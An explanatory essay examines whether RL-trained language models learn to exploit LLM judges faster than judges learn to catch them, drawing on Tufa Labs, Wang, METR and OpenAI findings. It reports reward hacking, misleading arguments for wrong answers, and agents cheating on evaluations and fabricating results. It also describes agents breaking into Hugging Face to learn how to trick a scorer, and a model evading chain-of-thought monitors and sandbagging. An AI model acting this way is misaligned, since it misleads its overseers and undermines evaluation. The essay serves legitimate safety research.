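# Do AI models learn to exploit their judges faster than judges learn to detect exploitation?

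## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, a program can often do the scoring. Most other work has no answer key, so developers increasingly use a second language model, or a copy of the model in training, to score the answers. The model in training can then raise its scores either by getting better at the task or by writing wrong answers that the scorer accepts.

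In May 2025, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues at Tufa Labs, an AI research laboratory, published *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They asked, but left open, whether "models' ability to exploit judges improves faster than judges' ability to detect exploitation" as models become more capable. They expected the long-run stability of self-supervised improvement to depend heavily on the answer. Self-supervised improvement here means repeated training in which a model's own judgments, or those of a sibling model, supply the reward.

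They asked partly for a practical reason. Writing a program that checks every property of a good M4 bolt takes a lot of engineering, while a person can tell fairly quickly by looking whether a bolt meets the specification. If a language model can make that judgment, reinforcement learning becomes possible in many fields where writing such a program would be impractical. The other reason came from their own runs, in which a small judge accepted wrong answers once a model was trained against it, while a larger judge seemed to resist. This gave them a tentative hope that the reliability of judges might grow faster than the sophistication of exploits, "at least in formal reasoning domains".

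### Training a policy against a judge

The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model whose verdict serves as the reward. Some judges output yes or no. A judge that outputs a score is called a reward model.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) uses a setup small enough to follow from start to finish. The policy is a Qwen2.5 model (an open family from Alibaba) with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. At each step, the policy receives eight new problems and writes eight answers to each, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge reads a problem and one answer, and is asked whether the final answer is correct, yes or no. It is a reference-free judge, meaning that it isn't shown a correct solution. The reward is a number between 0 and 1, computed from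 how strongly the judge favours "yes" over "no".

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer only with the other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Wang ran this for 150 to 250 steps, or 9,600 to 16,000 judged answers, with a frozen judge, meaning one that is not updated while the policy trains against it.

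Judges can miss simple errors, as one of Wang's problems shows. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The task is to find how many they drew altogether. At training step 57, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28, but wrote that they add up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave this answer a score of 0.82 and accepted it.

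Suppose the policy answers this problem eight times. Five answers end in 41, which is correct, and three end in 31, which is wrong. The judge accepts four of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 4/5. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 1/3. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the group's average reward is 0.625, and GRPO assigns about +0.77 to every accepted answer and about −1.29 to every rejected one. GRPO therefore reinforces the accepted 31 as strongly as each accepted 41, and discourages the correct answer that the judge rejected.

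Many steps later, the policy might still get five of eight answers right, but write all three wrong ones in the style the judge accepted before. The judge accepts all three. Acceptances have risen from five to seven while correct answers have stayed at five. This is exploitation, also called reward hacking or judge hacking, which means a rise in the judge's verdict without a matching rise in true quality. Detection is the judge's ability to reject answers that look good but are not, including answers that training has optimised to pass.

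Training reinforces whichever errors the judge misses, so the policy need not represent the judge or aim to deceive it. The answer 31, for example, contains no trick. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, defines reward hacking more narrowly, as a special kind of false positive in which an agent actively seeks out a shortcut, such as fetching the finished fix from the internet. The broader usage seems better for asking which ability grows faster, because false positives teach the policy the wrong thing whether or not the agent sought a shortcut.

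### Measuring exploitation

A false-positive rate means little on its own, because a judge that rejects everything has a rate of zero but is useless for training. Wang therefore set each pairing's acceptance threshold before training, at the point where the judge passed 80% of the correct answers, and then measured the false-positive rate at that threshold. For the pairing that produced the answer 31, the rate rose from 0.22 at the start to 0.54 late in training. On 200 problems kept out of training, the policy's accuracy was 0.61 both at the start and at step 150, but the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.66 to 0.78.

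Judges also make mistakes before any training has happened, and weak judges make more of them. Anyone who counts those initial mistakes as exploitation will find that weak judges are badly hacked at step zero. Wang corrects for this with a "fooled fraction",

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ the rate at the start. It gives the share of the judge's remaining room for error that training has used up. In the pairing above it comes to (0.54 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or about 0.41. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) handles the same problem by sorting accepted wrong answers into families. The policy answers 100 evaluation problems twice, every ten steps, and a family counts as exploited only when its share of these 200 answers stands at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a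 row.

It also matters how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Counting steps is a crude measure because step size depends on the learning rate and other settings, so researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. To estimate it, they sample many answers from the trained policy, take the natural logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, and average the results. If the wrong answer 31 had a 1% chance at the start and has a 20% chance now, it contributes ln 20, or about 3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A KL budget is a limit on this average. In Wang's runs, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer by the time the fooled fraction of a 3-billion-parameter judge reached 0.3. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy facing a 7-billion-parameter judge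 had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though only two of the four runs have this measurement.

Developers usually enforce the budget softly, through a penalty. In the form given by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

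where r is the reward for answer y to question x, π is the policy, π_ref is the policy it started from, and β sets the price of moving away. The survey also explains why distance should matter. Early in training, answers with a high reward tend to be good answers. Further out, the policy starts to produce text of a kind that was rare in the judge's own training, and there the link between reward and quality weakens. Overoptimisation is the stage at which more training still raises the judge's score while true quality stalls or falls. Wang left the penalty out altogether and only measured the distance, so those runs show what happens when nothing holds the policy back.

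All of these measures need ground truth, an independent check of correctness, such as a known answer, that the experimenter has and the judge does not. When no such check exists, experimenters sometimes use a stronger learned model instead, called a gold judge, which can itself be wrong.

Even with an answer key, "a matching rise in true quality" is hard to establish, because a higher score after a short run is weak evidence that a policy has learned to solve new problems. In the first 50 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of Wang's larger policy rose by 0.23 on randomly sampled answers, but by only 0.035, which is within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next word. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. Rewarding the same policy with the true answers raised the second kind of accuracy by 0.054 after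 150 steps, so the policy had room to improve, but the judges' rewards had produced no detectable improvement.

### The Tufa Labs experiments

Simonds and colleagues used the same kind of loop, with GRPO and a frozen, reference-free judge that returned "correct" or "incorrect". The judge saw only the question and the part of the policy's output between answer tags, so the policy could not sway the verdict with surrounding commentary.

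The paper's first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. The policy, the model being trained to solve the puzzles, was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 7B. A frozen copy of the same model judged its solutions under one of four prompts, ranging from loosely worded to very explicit. A conventional program checked the solutions and the judge's verdicts in the background. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under every prompt. Then, under three of the four prompts, the policy began to get wrong solutions past the judge using what the paper describes as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The judge's rejections of wrong solutions fell sharply, and the policy's reward diverged from its real success rate. This did not happen under the most explicit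 prompt, where the policy improved by about 20% over its starting level, much as it did when the checking program supplied the reward.

The same judge, with the same weights, was exploitable or robust depending on a paragraph of instructions, so the ability to detect exploitation evidently does not depend only on model size. But people arrived at the robust prompt by repeatedly redesigning it to reduce false positives, which they had a program to count. Self-judging is supposed to be useful in fields without such a program, where it would have been much harder to know which of the four prompts to trust.

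The second task was a set of fairly simple integrals with known solutions. Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own answers with false-positive and false-negative rates of around 10% each, and still improved. Its measured false-positive rate rose gradually during training, but the true rate is uncertain because some apparent false positives may have been correct answers in a format that the checking software could not read.

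The harder test was the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a competition for undergraduate and graduate students. The exam has 20 problems, and most participants score between 15 and 30%. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote its own practice problems, about 9,000 variants, using a method from earlier work at the same laboratory. It then solved them and learned from the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself. It scored 43% on the exam, which the paper gives as an 8% improvement over the base model. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 42%. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so the lead over GPT-4o is a fifth of a problem and the improvement over the base model is less than two problems. Progress then levelled off, and the researchers suspected that the judge was holding the trained model back because it had stayed at the level of the original model.

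In the last experiment GPT-4o served as the judge. The policy was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on the outputs of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it started at 50%, above the judge's own 42%. It rose to 67% and was still improving when the authors stopped because of the cost of using GPT-4o. The capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between judge and policy, ran against the judge on this exam, and the judge's verdicts were still good enough to learn from. (Why judging might be easier than solving is part of the case for detection.)

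Simonds and colleagues also report that GPT-4o resisted exploitation and was much less sensitive to the wording of its prompt than the Qwen judge. Their optimism rests on this observation, which is weaker evidence than the rise in the exam score. The policy changed along with the judge, so comparing the two sets of runs does not show how much of the difference was due to the judge. The GPT-4o run also ended early. On Countdown, the exploits appeared only after a stretch in which every prompt looked sound, and a policy that is still improving when training stops may not have reached that point.

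The experiments used two judges and two policies of the same size. Every task was arithmetic or calculus with a short answer that software can check. The judges stayed fixed during training. Showing that one ability grows faster than another requires measuring both at several levels of capability, which these runs were not designed to do. They show that exploitation happens and that careful design can prevent it for a while in one kind of task.

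### What "faster" could mean

The question as Simonds and colleagues phrased it can describe a policy that grows while the judge stays fixed, a judge that grows while the policy stays fixed, or both growing together. The answer may differ among these cases, and people sometimes disagree about the evidence because they have different cases in mind.

When the judge is fixed, the policy can still grow, either through further training or by starting from a larger model. The evidence on further training leans towards the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, reports that every policy its researchers trained directly on a language model's rewards learned to hack the judge. The researchers hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in the process prevents it. If they are right, we still need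 to measure how long a given judge lasts before the policy learns to hack it. Testing whether a larger policy learns to hack the judge sooner than a smaller one requires separate runs with the judge held constant.

A developer choosing a judge for an existing model faces the case in which the judge grows and the policy stays fixed. Better judges seem to help. Scale Labs found that stronger verifiers substantially reduced exploitation on medical and science tasks but did not eliminate it. This is useful for anyone training a small model, who can usually find a much better model to judge it, but the developer of the most capable model available has to use that model itself or a weaker one.

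Long-run self-supervised improvement depends on what happens when the policy and the judge both grow, because each new model is a stronger policy and also the best candidate for the next judge. Let E(p, j) be the amount of exploitation that training produces with a policy of ability p and a judge of ability j, measured, for example, by Wang's fooled fraction at the end of a run. Experiments with a fixed judge show how E changes with p, and experiments with a fixed policy show how it changes with j. In self-supervised improvement the two abilities rise together, so exploitation outpaces detection if E(c, c) increases with c. Suppose that doubling the size of the policy added 0.10 to the fooled fraction and doubling the size of the judge subtracted 0.15. Doubling both would then lower it by roughly 0.05, and detection would be slightly ahead. If the two numbers were swapped, each generation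 of models would be slightly worse at supervising itself than the one before.

Adding up separate effects in this way is only an approximation. It assumes that effects measured on small models carry over to large ones, and that it doesn't matter whether the judge and policy are unrelated models or copies of each other. The second assumption is doubtful. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

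Few experiments directly track what happens as a judge and a policy improve together. Tufa Labs kept the judge frozen in its runs and left simultaneous improvement to future work. Wang came closer by varying the size of both, but again with frozen judges and with policies no larger than 1.5 billion parameters. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy's capability grows, so the verifier has to evolve with it. On three sets of software-repair tasks, it reports that adding a model to filter out poorly specified problems and a monitor to watch the agent's behaviour cut the rate of tasks "solved" by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%. But engineers found the weaknesses and rebuilt the verifier, so these results don't show whether a judge would have kept up simply because the models underneath it were improving.

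## The case that exploitation grows faster

People who hold this view expect E(c, c) to rise with c because they think extra ability helps a policy exploit a judge more than it helps the judge detect exploitation. In their survey, Wang and colleagues defend a strong version of this view, proposing a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. Under this hypothesis, a judge compresses everything that matters about an answer into a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce, and more able policies search more effectively.

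The first part is hard to dispute, since no judge captures everything people want from an answer, though more capable judges presumably lose less in the compression. The hypothesis explains why blind spots exist, but it doesn't show that policies find them faster than judges get rid of them. That depends on how much effort it takes to find a blind spot compared with closing one.

### The policy needs only one flaw

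A policy can exploit a judge that rejects every kind of wrong answer but one. Suppose each answer the policy gives has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way the judge misses. The chance of at least one such answer in 500 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A judge that is ten times better lowers the chance to 0.1% per try, and the policy needs about 5,000 tries to reach the same probability. Even Wang's small training runs included more tries than that.

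GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, although finding a flaw once still doesn't change a policy much. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem, and the judge rejects seven of its eight wrong answers but accepts the other. The accepted answer then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each rejected answer gets about −0.38. When the judge accepts five of eight answers, each accepted answer gets only +0.77. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the policy can't solve.

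A KL budget offers less protection than one might expect. To go from giving a certain kind of answer 1% of the time to giving it every time, a policy has to move at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If it starts at 0.1%, the minimum is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An answer that is ten times rarer at the start therefore requires only 2.3 more nats. In Wang's measurements, the larger policy moved much further than either distance.

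The odds are worse for the judge, which has to handle every kind of wrong answer correctly to have no blind spots. Suppose there are 20 kinds, and the judge has a 95% chance of handling each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it has no blind spots is 0.95^20, or 36%. Raising that to 95% would require a 99.7% chance of handling each kind correctly. More capable policies can also write kinds of wrong answer that weaker ones couldn't, so the number of kinds grows as policies improve.

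However, a policy's attempts are far from independent. Its answers to similar problems resemble one another, so 5,000 attempts may explore no more than a few hundred independent ones would. Exploits also compete with correct answers for reward. On a problem that the policy solves in six of eight attempts, correct answers receive most of the reward, and an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts may disappear before training reinforces it. As the policy gets better at the task, it can earn more of its reward without exploits.

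The number of tries the policy needs to find a flaw also rises in proportion to the judge's improvement. If the next judge misses a tenth as many flaws and the next training run is only three times as long, the policy will find fewer flaws than before. The search argument works well against a frozen judge, because a long enough run will probably defeat any frozen judge that has a flaw within the policy's reach. When both models improve, the outcome depends on whether the judge's misses become rarer faster than the policy's tries grow in number and variety, and probability theory can't supply either rate.

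### What a better judge costs

Training a judge on more data is one way to make its misses rarer. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how much data this might take. They consider a reward model trained on M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. A policy then maximises the reward model's score within a KL budget of K nats. They find that the gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

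The result comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where Δ is the gain in true quality over the starting policy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The bound combines two limits. With a budget of K nats, a policy can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so the first limit is about σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those others gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of roughly 2pM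 relevant answers. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of the bound.

A developer who wants to use a budget of K nats therefore needs log M to be about as large as K. Ignoring constants, K = 10 requires e^10 (about 22,000) comparisons, and K = 15 requires e^15 (about 3.3 million), which is 148 times as much data for a gain only 22% larger. Doubling the gain available at K = 10 would require K = 40 and more than 10^17 comparisons. If only 1% of the possible answers are relevant to a given question, each of these totals is a hundred times larger, but they still grow exponentially with K.

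A policy may need far less data to move a given distance from its starting point than a judge needs to stay useful at that distance. Picking the best of many samples takes on the order of e^K samples to reach K nats, but reinforcement learning builds up a change gradually. Wang's larger policy moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats within at most 16,000 judged answers. By the law, a judge would need between 700,000 and 7 million comparisons to stay useful at that distance. These figures are only loosely comparable, because a policy in training also drifts in ways unrelated to the reward, and Wang's judges didn't learn from a dataset of this kind.

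To test the law, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They paired the answers, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold judge, picked the better one in each pair. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, had the small reward model pick the one it scored highest among N of them, and looked for the N at which the gold judge rated the picked answers highest.

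The height of this peak closely followed the predicted curve, the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Across all settings it explained 94.7% to 99.2%, including those where noise made a third of the labels contradict the gold judge's ranking.

The exact form is less certain. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fits about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only about doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves look much alike over that range. Under either curve, each further gain requires multiplying the data, and the argument that exploitation grows faster relies on this.

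The test also stopped at about 8 nats, the distance reached by choosing the best of 8,192 answers, which is too short a distance for the harm to become dramatic. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a policy, and their labels came from a model, not people.

The assumption of independence seems to me the weakest point. In the theory, learning that one answer is wrong gives a judge no information about any other answer. But a language model that has learned to add can reject a wrong sum without any comparison data for that problem. The small reward models in the experiment also generalised to new prompts, yet their gains still followed the curve. So generalisation doesn't rule out the law, but it may matter far more for a large judge with a good grasp of the subject than for a small reward model that has to learn preferences from examples.

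The failure this law describes is also fairly mild. When K exceeds log M, the best achievable quality levels off rather than collapsing. Aouad and colleagues measured peak quality, so their curve applies to a developer who stops training in time. A developer who continues may see quality fall, as it did in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). Under this law, self-supervised improvement would slow down, and more training would mostly raise scores. The law does not imply that policies become ever better at deceiving their judges.

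### Sudden exploits and persuasive wrong answers

Developers could manage a gradual decline by watching for it. But some exploits may appear only once a policy is capable enough, in which case tests on the current model would give little warning of the next model's exploits.

The classic evidence predates language-model judges. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine rewards that each departed from the true goal, and tested them on agents whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude. Under five of the rewards, true performance fell as the agents grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at some threshold, which the researchers call a phase transition.

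In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp never arrived. Extrapolating from the small policies would not have predicted this.

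*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites this work to argue that rewards become harder to specify as policies become more capable. It adds that closer scrutiny will help less once policies have situational awareness (knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how people train and test them).

The rewards in these experiments were fixed formulas, however. A formula for average speed can't flag a car that never moves, but a language model that reads a description of the scene might. Greater ability also didn't always do harm. One of the Riverraid rewards encouraged the agent to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true measure was the game score. Larger agents shot less but flew better, and earned more points by passing more checkpoints. Pan and colleagues show that sudden exploits can happen, but their experiments don't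 show how common they are when the reward is a judge's verdict.

The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* makes a similar argument about language models, based on specific cases. Many of the hacks it describes would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, so their frequency should jump once models can carry them out. According to the post, the effect of further gains in ability is an open question. A more able model might hack more often because it can, or less often because it can do the task properly.

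A policy can learn to argue well for wrong answers, which can mislead a judge that reads arguments but not a formula. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human approval, to train two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories and the other wrote programs. The researchers then hired people to check the results, giving them three minutes for each answer about a story and ten minutes for each program.

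Human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness hardly changed. People's false-positive rate on the story questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. After training, the model used selective or invented evidence to defend wrong answers about the stories. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

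A later check undermines part of these results, which would otherwise be strong evidence for the exploitation view. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories from around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. If neither the policy nor the judge can tell which answer is right, training can only make the arguments sound better.

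Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and a reward model that could both read the whole story, and with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. They blame the missing text for the original result, but in a control run that kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text seems to explain why the original policy learned so little, while the older model or the prompts probably contributed to the hacking.

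The check covers one reward model on one task, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic for human evaluation. This reply has some merit, because people and models often have to judge work without everything its author had. But if missing information drives the effect, giving it to the judge may help more than making the judge smarter.

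### What the most capable models have done

Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks on the evaluator, in which an answer takes advantage of a judge's biases, from attacks on the environment, in which an agent interferes with the tests, logs or tools around its task. Much of the evidence about the most capable models concerns attacks on the environment. These can defeat a program that only counts passed tests, and engineers can often prevent them by isolating the tests better. Evidence that a model games its tests shows that it can look for shortcuts, but not whether a judge reading its work would have noticed.

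In tests before OpenAI released o3 in 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found some reward hacking in 1 to 2% of the model's attempts. By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

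When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, as it normally does, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly on par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving those runs out raised the estimate to 71 hours. Counting them as successes, as an evaluator who missed the cheating would have done, raised it to more than 270 hours, over twenty times the first figure. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also warns that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so the figure for o3 and the finding about Sol don't form a trend line.

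METR did catch the cheating, however, and it had access to the model's raw reasoning. It found this reassuring, because a developer that catches open misbehaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. It also gave a warning that matters for reading any later result: if future models show far fewer visible faults, they may have learned to evade detection. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

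Some of Sol's misbehaviour was aimed at readers rather than test programs. According to R&D World, a trade publication, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Fabricating results is closer to the kind of exploitation that would fool a judge.

A policy can exploit a judge without knowing how the judge works, but some agents have tried to find out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common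 stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents were partly wrong about the scorer, because they expected it to fail them for obvious cheating.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, provides evidence for both sides of the argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests unnoticed, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

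OpenAI attributes the change partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. This gain in ability directly leaves a monitor with less written reasoning to check, as the exploitation view predicts. But most of these findings come from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can but not that it does so unprompted. Astra also still appears to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

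Meanwhile, the rates of misbehaviour that OpenAI measured fell, in some cases to zero. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives these figures from the company's own tests:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target in a security task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Trying to get around a denial by an automatic reviewer | 0.29% | 0.00% |
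| Misbehaviour in computer tasks chosen to provoke it | 22.0% | 2.4% |

In OpenAI's tests on the computer tasks, the rate also fell for Anthropic's models, from 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 9.5% for its successor, Fable 5.1. These declines suggest that greater ability doesn't automatically bring more exploitation. Developers can evidently reduce the kinds of misbehaviour they know about, at least on their own tests. OpenAI designed the security test in response to the Hugging Face incident, so the test measures a weakness the company already knew it had to fix.

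Only the figures for the automatic reviewer, which approves or denies actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, come close to measuring a contest between a policy and a judge. According to OpenAI, Astra never tried to get around a denial, even when the company had deliberately made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible to complete without evading it. The improvement is encouraging but small in absolute terms, because Sol rarely tried either.

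OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and the monitor catches 60% of those cases, so it flags 6% of tasks. That rate would fall to 3% if the next model misbehaved half as often and the monitor still caught 60% of cases, or if the model misbehaved as often and the monitor caught only 30%. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so the monitor may have flagged Astra less because it missed more.

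Reduced visibility is a less plausible explanation for the security test result, because that test concerns what the model did. It would have to hide nearly every case to turn 48.2% into zero. A model might still behave well because it recognises a test, and METR had already seen Sol reason about its evaluation environment. METR doubts that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could show whether a model has improved or has only become better at evading its monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

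## The case that detection keeps pace or pulls ahead

People who expect detection to keep pace think that extra ability helps a model more in judging than in exploiting. On this view E(c, c), the exploitation when policy and judge are equally able, stays level or falls as both improve. Their main reason is that judging is easier, since the policy has to find a solution while the judge only has to recognise one. If so, a judge can be less able than the policy it trains, which would explain how GPT-4o could usefully train a policy that outscored it on the integration exam.

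### Checking is often easier than producing

In the numbers game Countdown, finding an answer can take far more work than checking one. To make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a solver that tries everything can put the four numbers in 24 orders, place the brackets in 5 ways and fill the three gaps with any of 4 operations. That makes 24 × 5 × 4³ = 7,680 expressions, and leaving out some of the numbers adds another 820. A good solver won't need to try them all, because many are duplicates, such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, and more than one equals 19. But to check (7 × 3) − 2, you only have to work out that 7 × 3 is 21 and 21 − 2 is 19, and confirm that each number comes from the list and appears once. With six numbers, there are about 31 million expressions that use all of them, but working one out takes only five operations.

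*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general. A solver has to find a valid chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test a given chain. Models can also learn to check without learning to solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports experiments in which models with a billion parameters learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) without learning to produce them.

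These comparisons are between checking an answer and producing a correct one, but a policy that exploits its judge has to produce a wrong answer that passes. If the check covers everything that makes an answer correct, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes a mistake, however able the policy becomes. A judge that gets 2% of arithmetic operations wrong completes a five-step check without a mistake about 90% of the time, and lowering that error rate to 0.1% raises the figure to 99.5%. On tasks like Countdown, then, policies should have less and less to exploit as models improve.

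However, a check only helps if the judge carries it out. In the Tufa Labs runs, a few calculations would have exposed any wrong Countdown solution, but the judge came to accept wrong ones under three of the four prompts.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check completely, because the checker has to decide whether the writer has justified each step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. Each model then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models graded a larger share of their steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judges may therefore not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

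This comparison overstates the judge's ability. A judge that approves every step agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that are right, so its grading score equals the solving score. A grading score above the solving score shows only that the judge rejects more wrong steps than right ones. The weaker language models in the study approved almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B approved roughly 90% of the wrong ones, based on the averages Pandit and colleagues report. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better judges, so checking a hard proof may require some ability to write one.

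Some of the errors that judges missed were easy to overlook. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model from ByteDance, approved both steps. Longer proofs are also harder to judge. A judge that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will reject 63% of sound proofs with 100 steps. A more lenient judge would fix this but would also miss more real errors.

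Judges are also less likely to reject a wrong answer when a stronger model wrote it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Variation in Verification*, where 15 models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then judged the answers. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no better a judge than a model with 7 billion parameters. Nobody had trained the models to get past these judges, so the stronger models' errors were harder to detect simply because those models were more capable.

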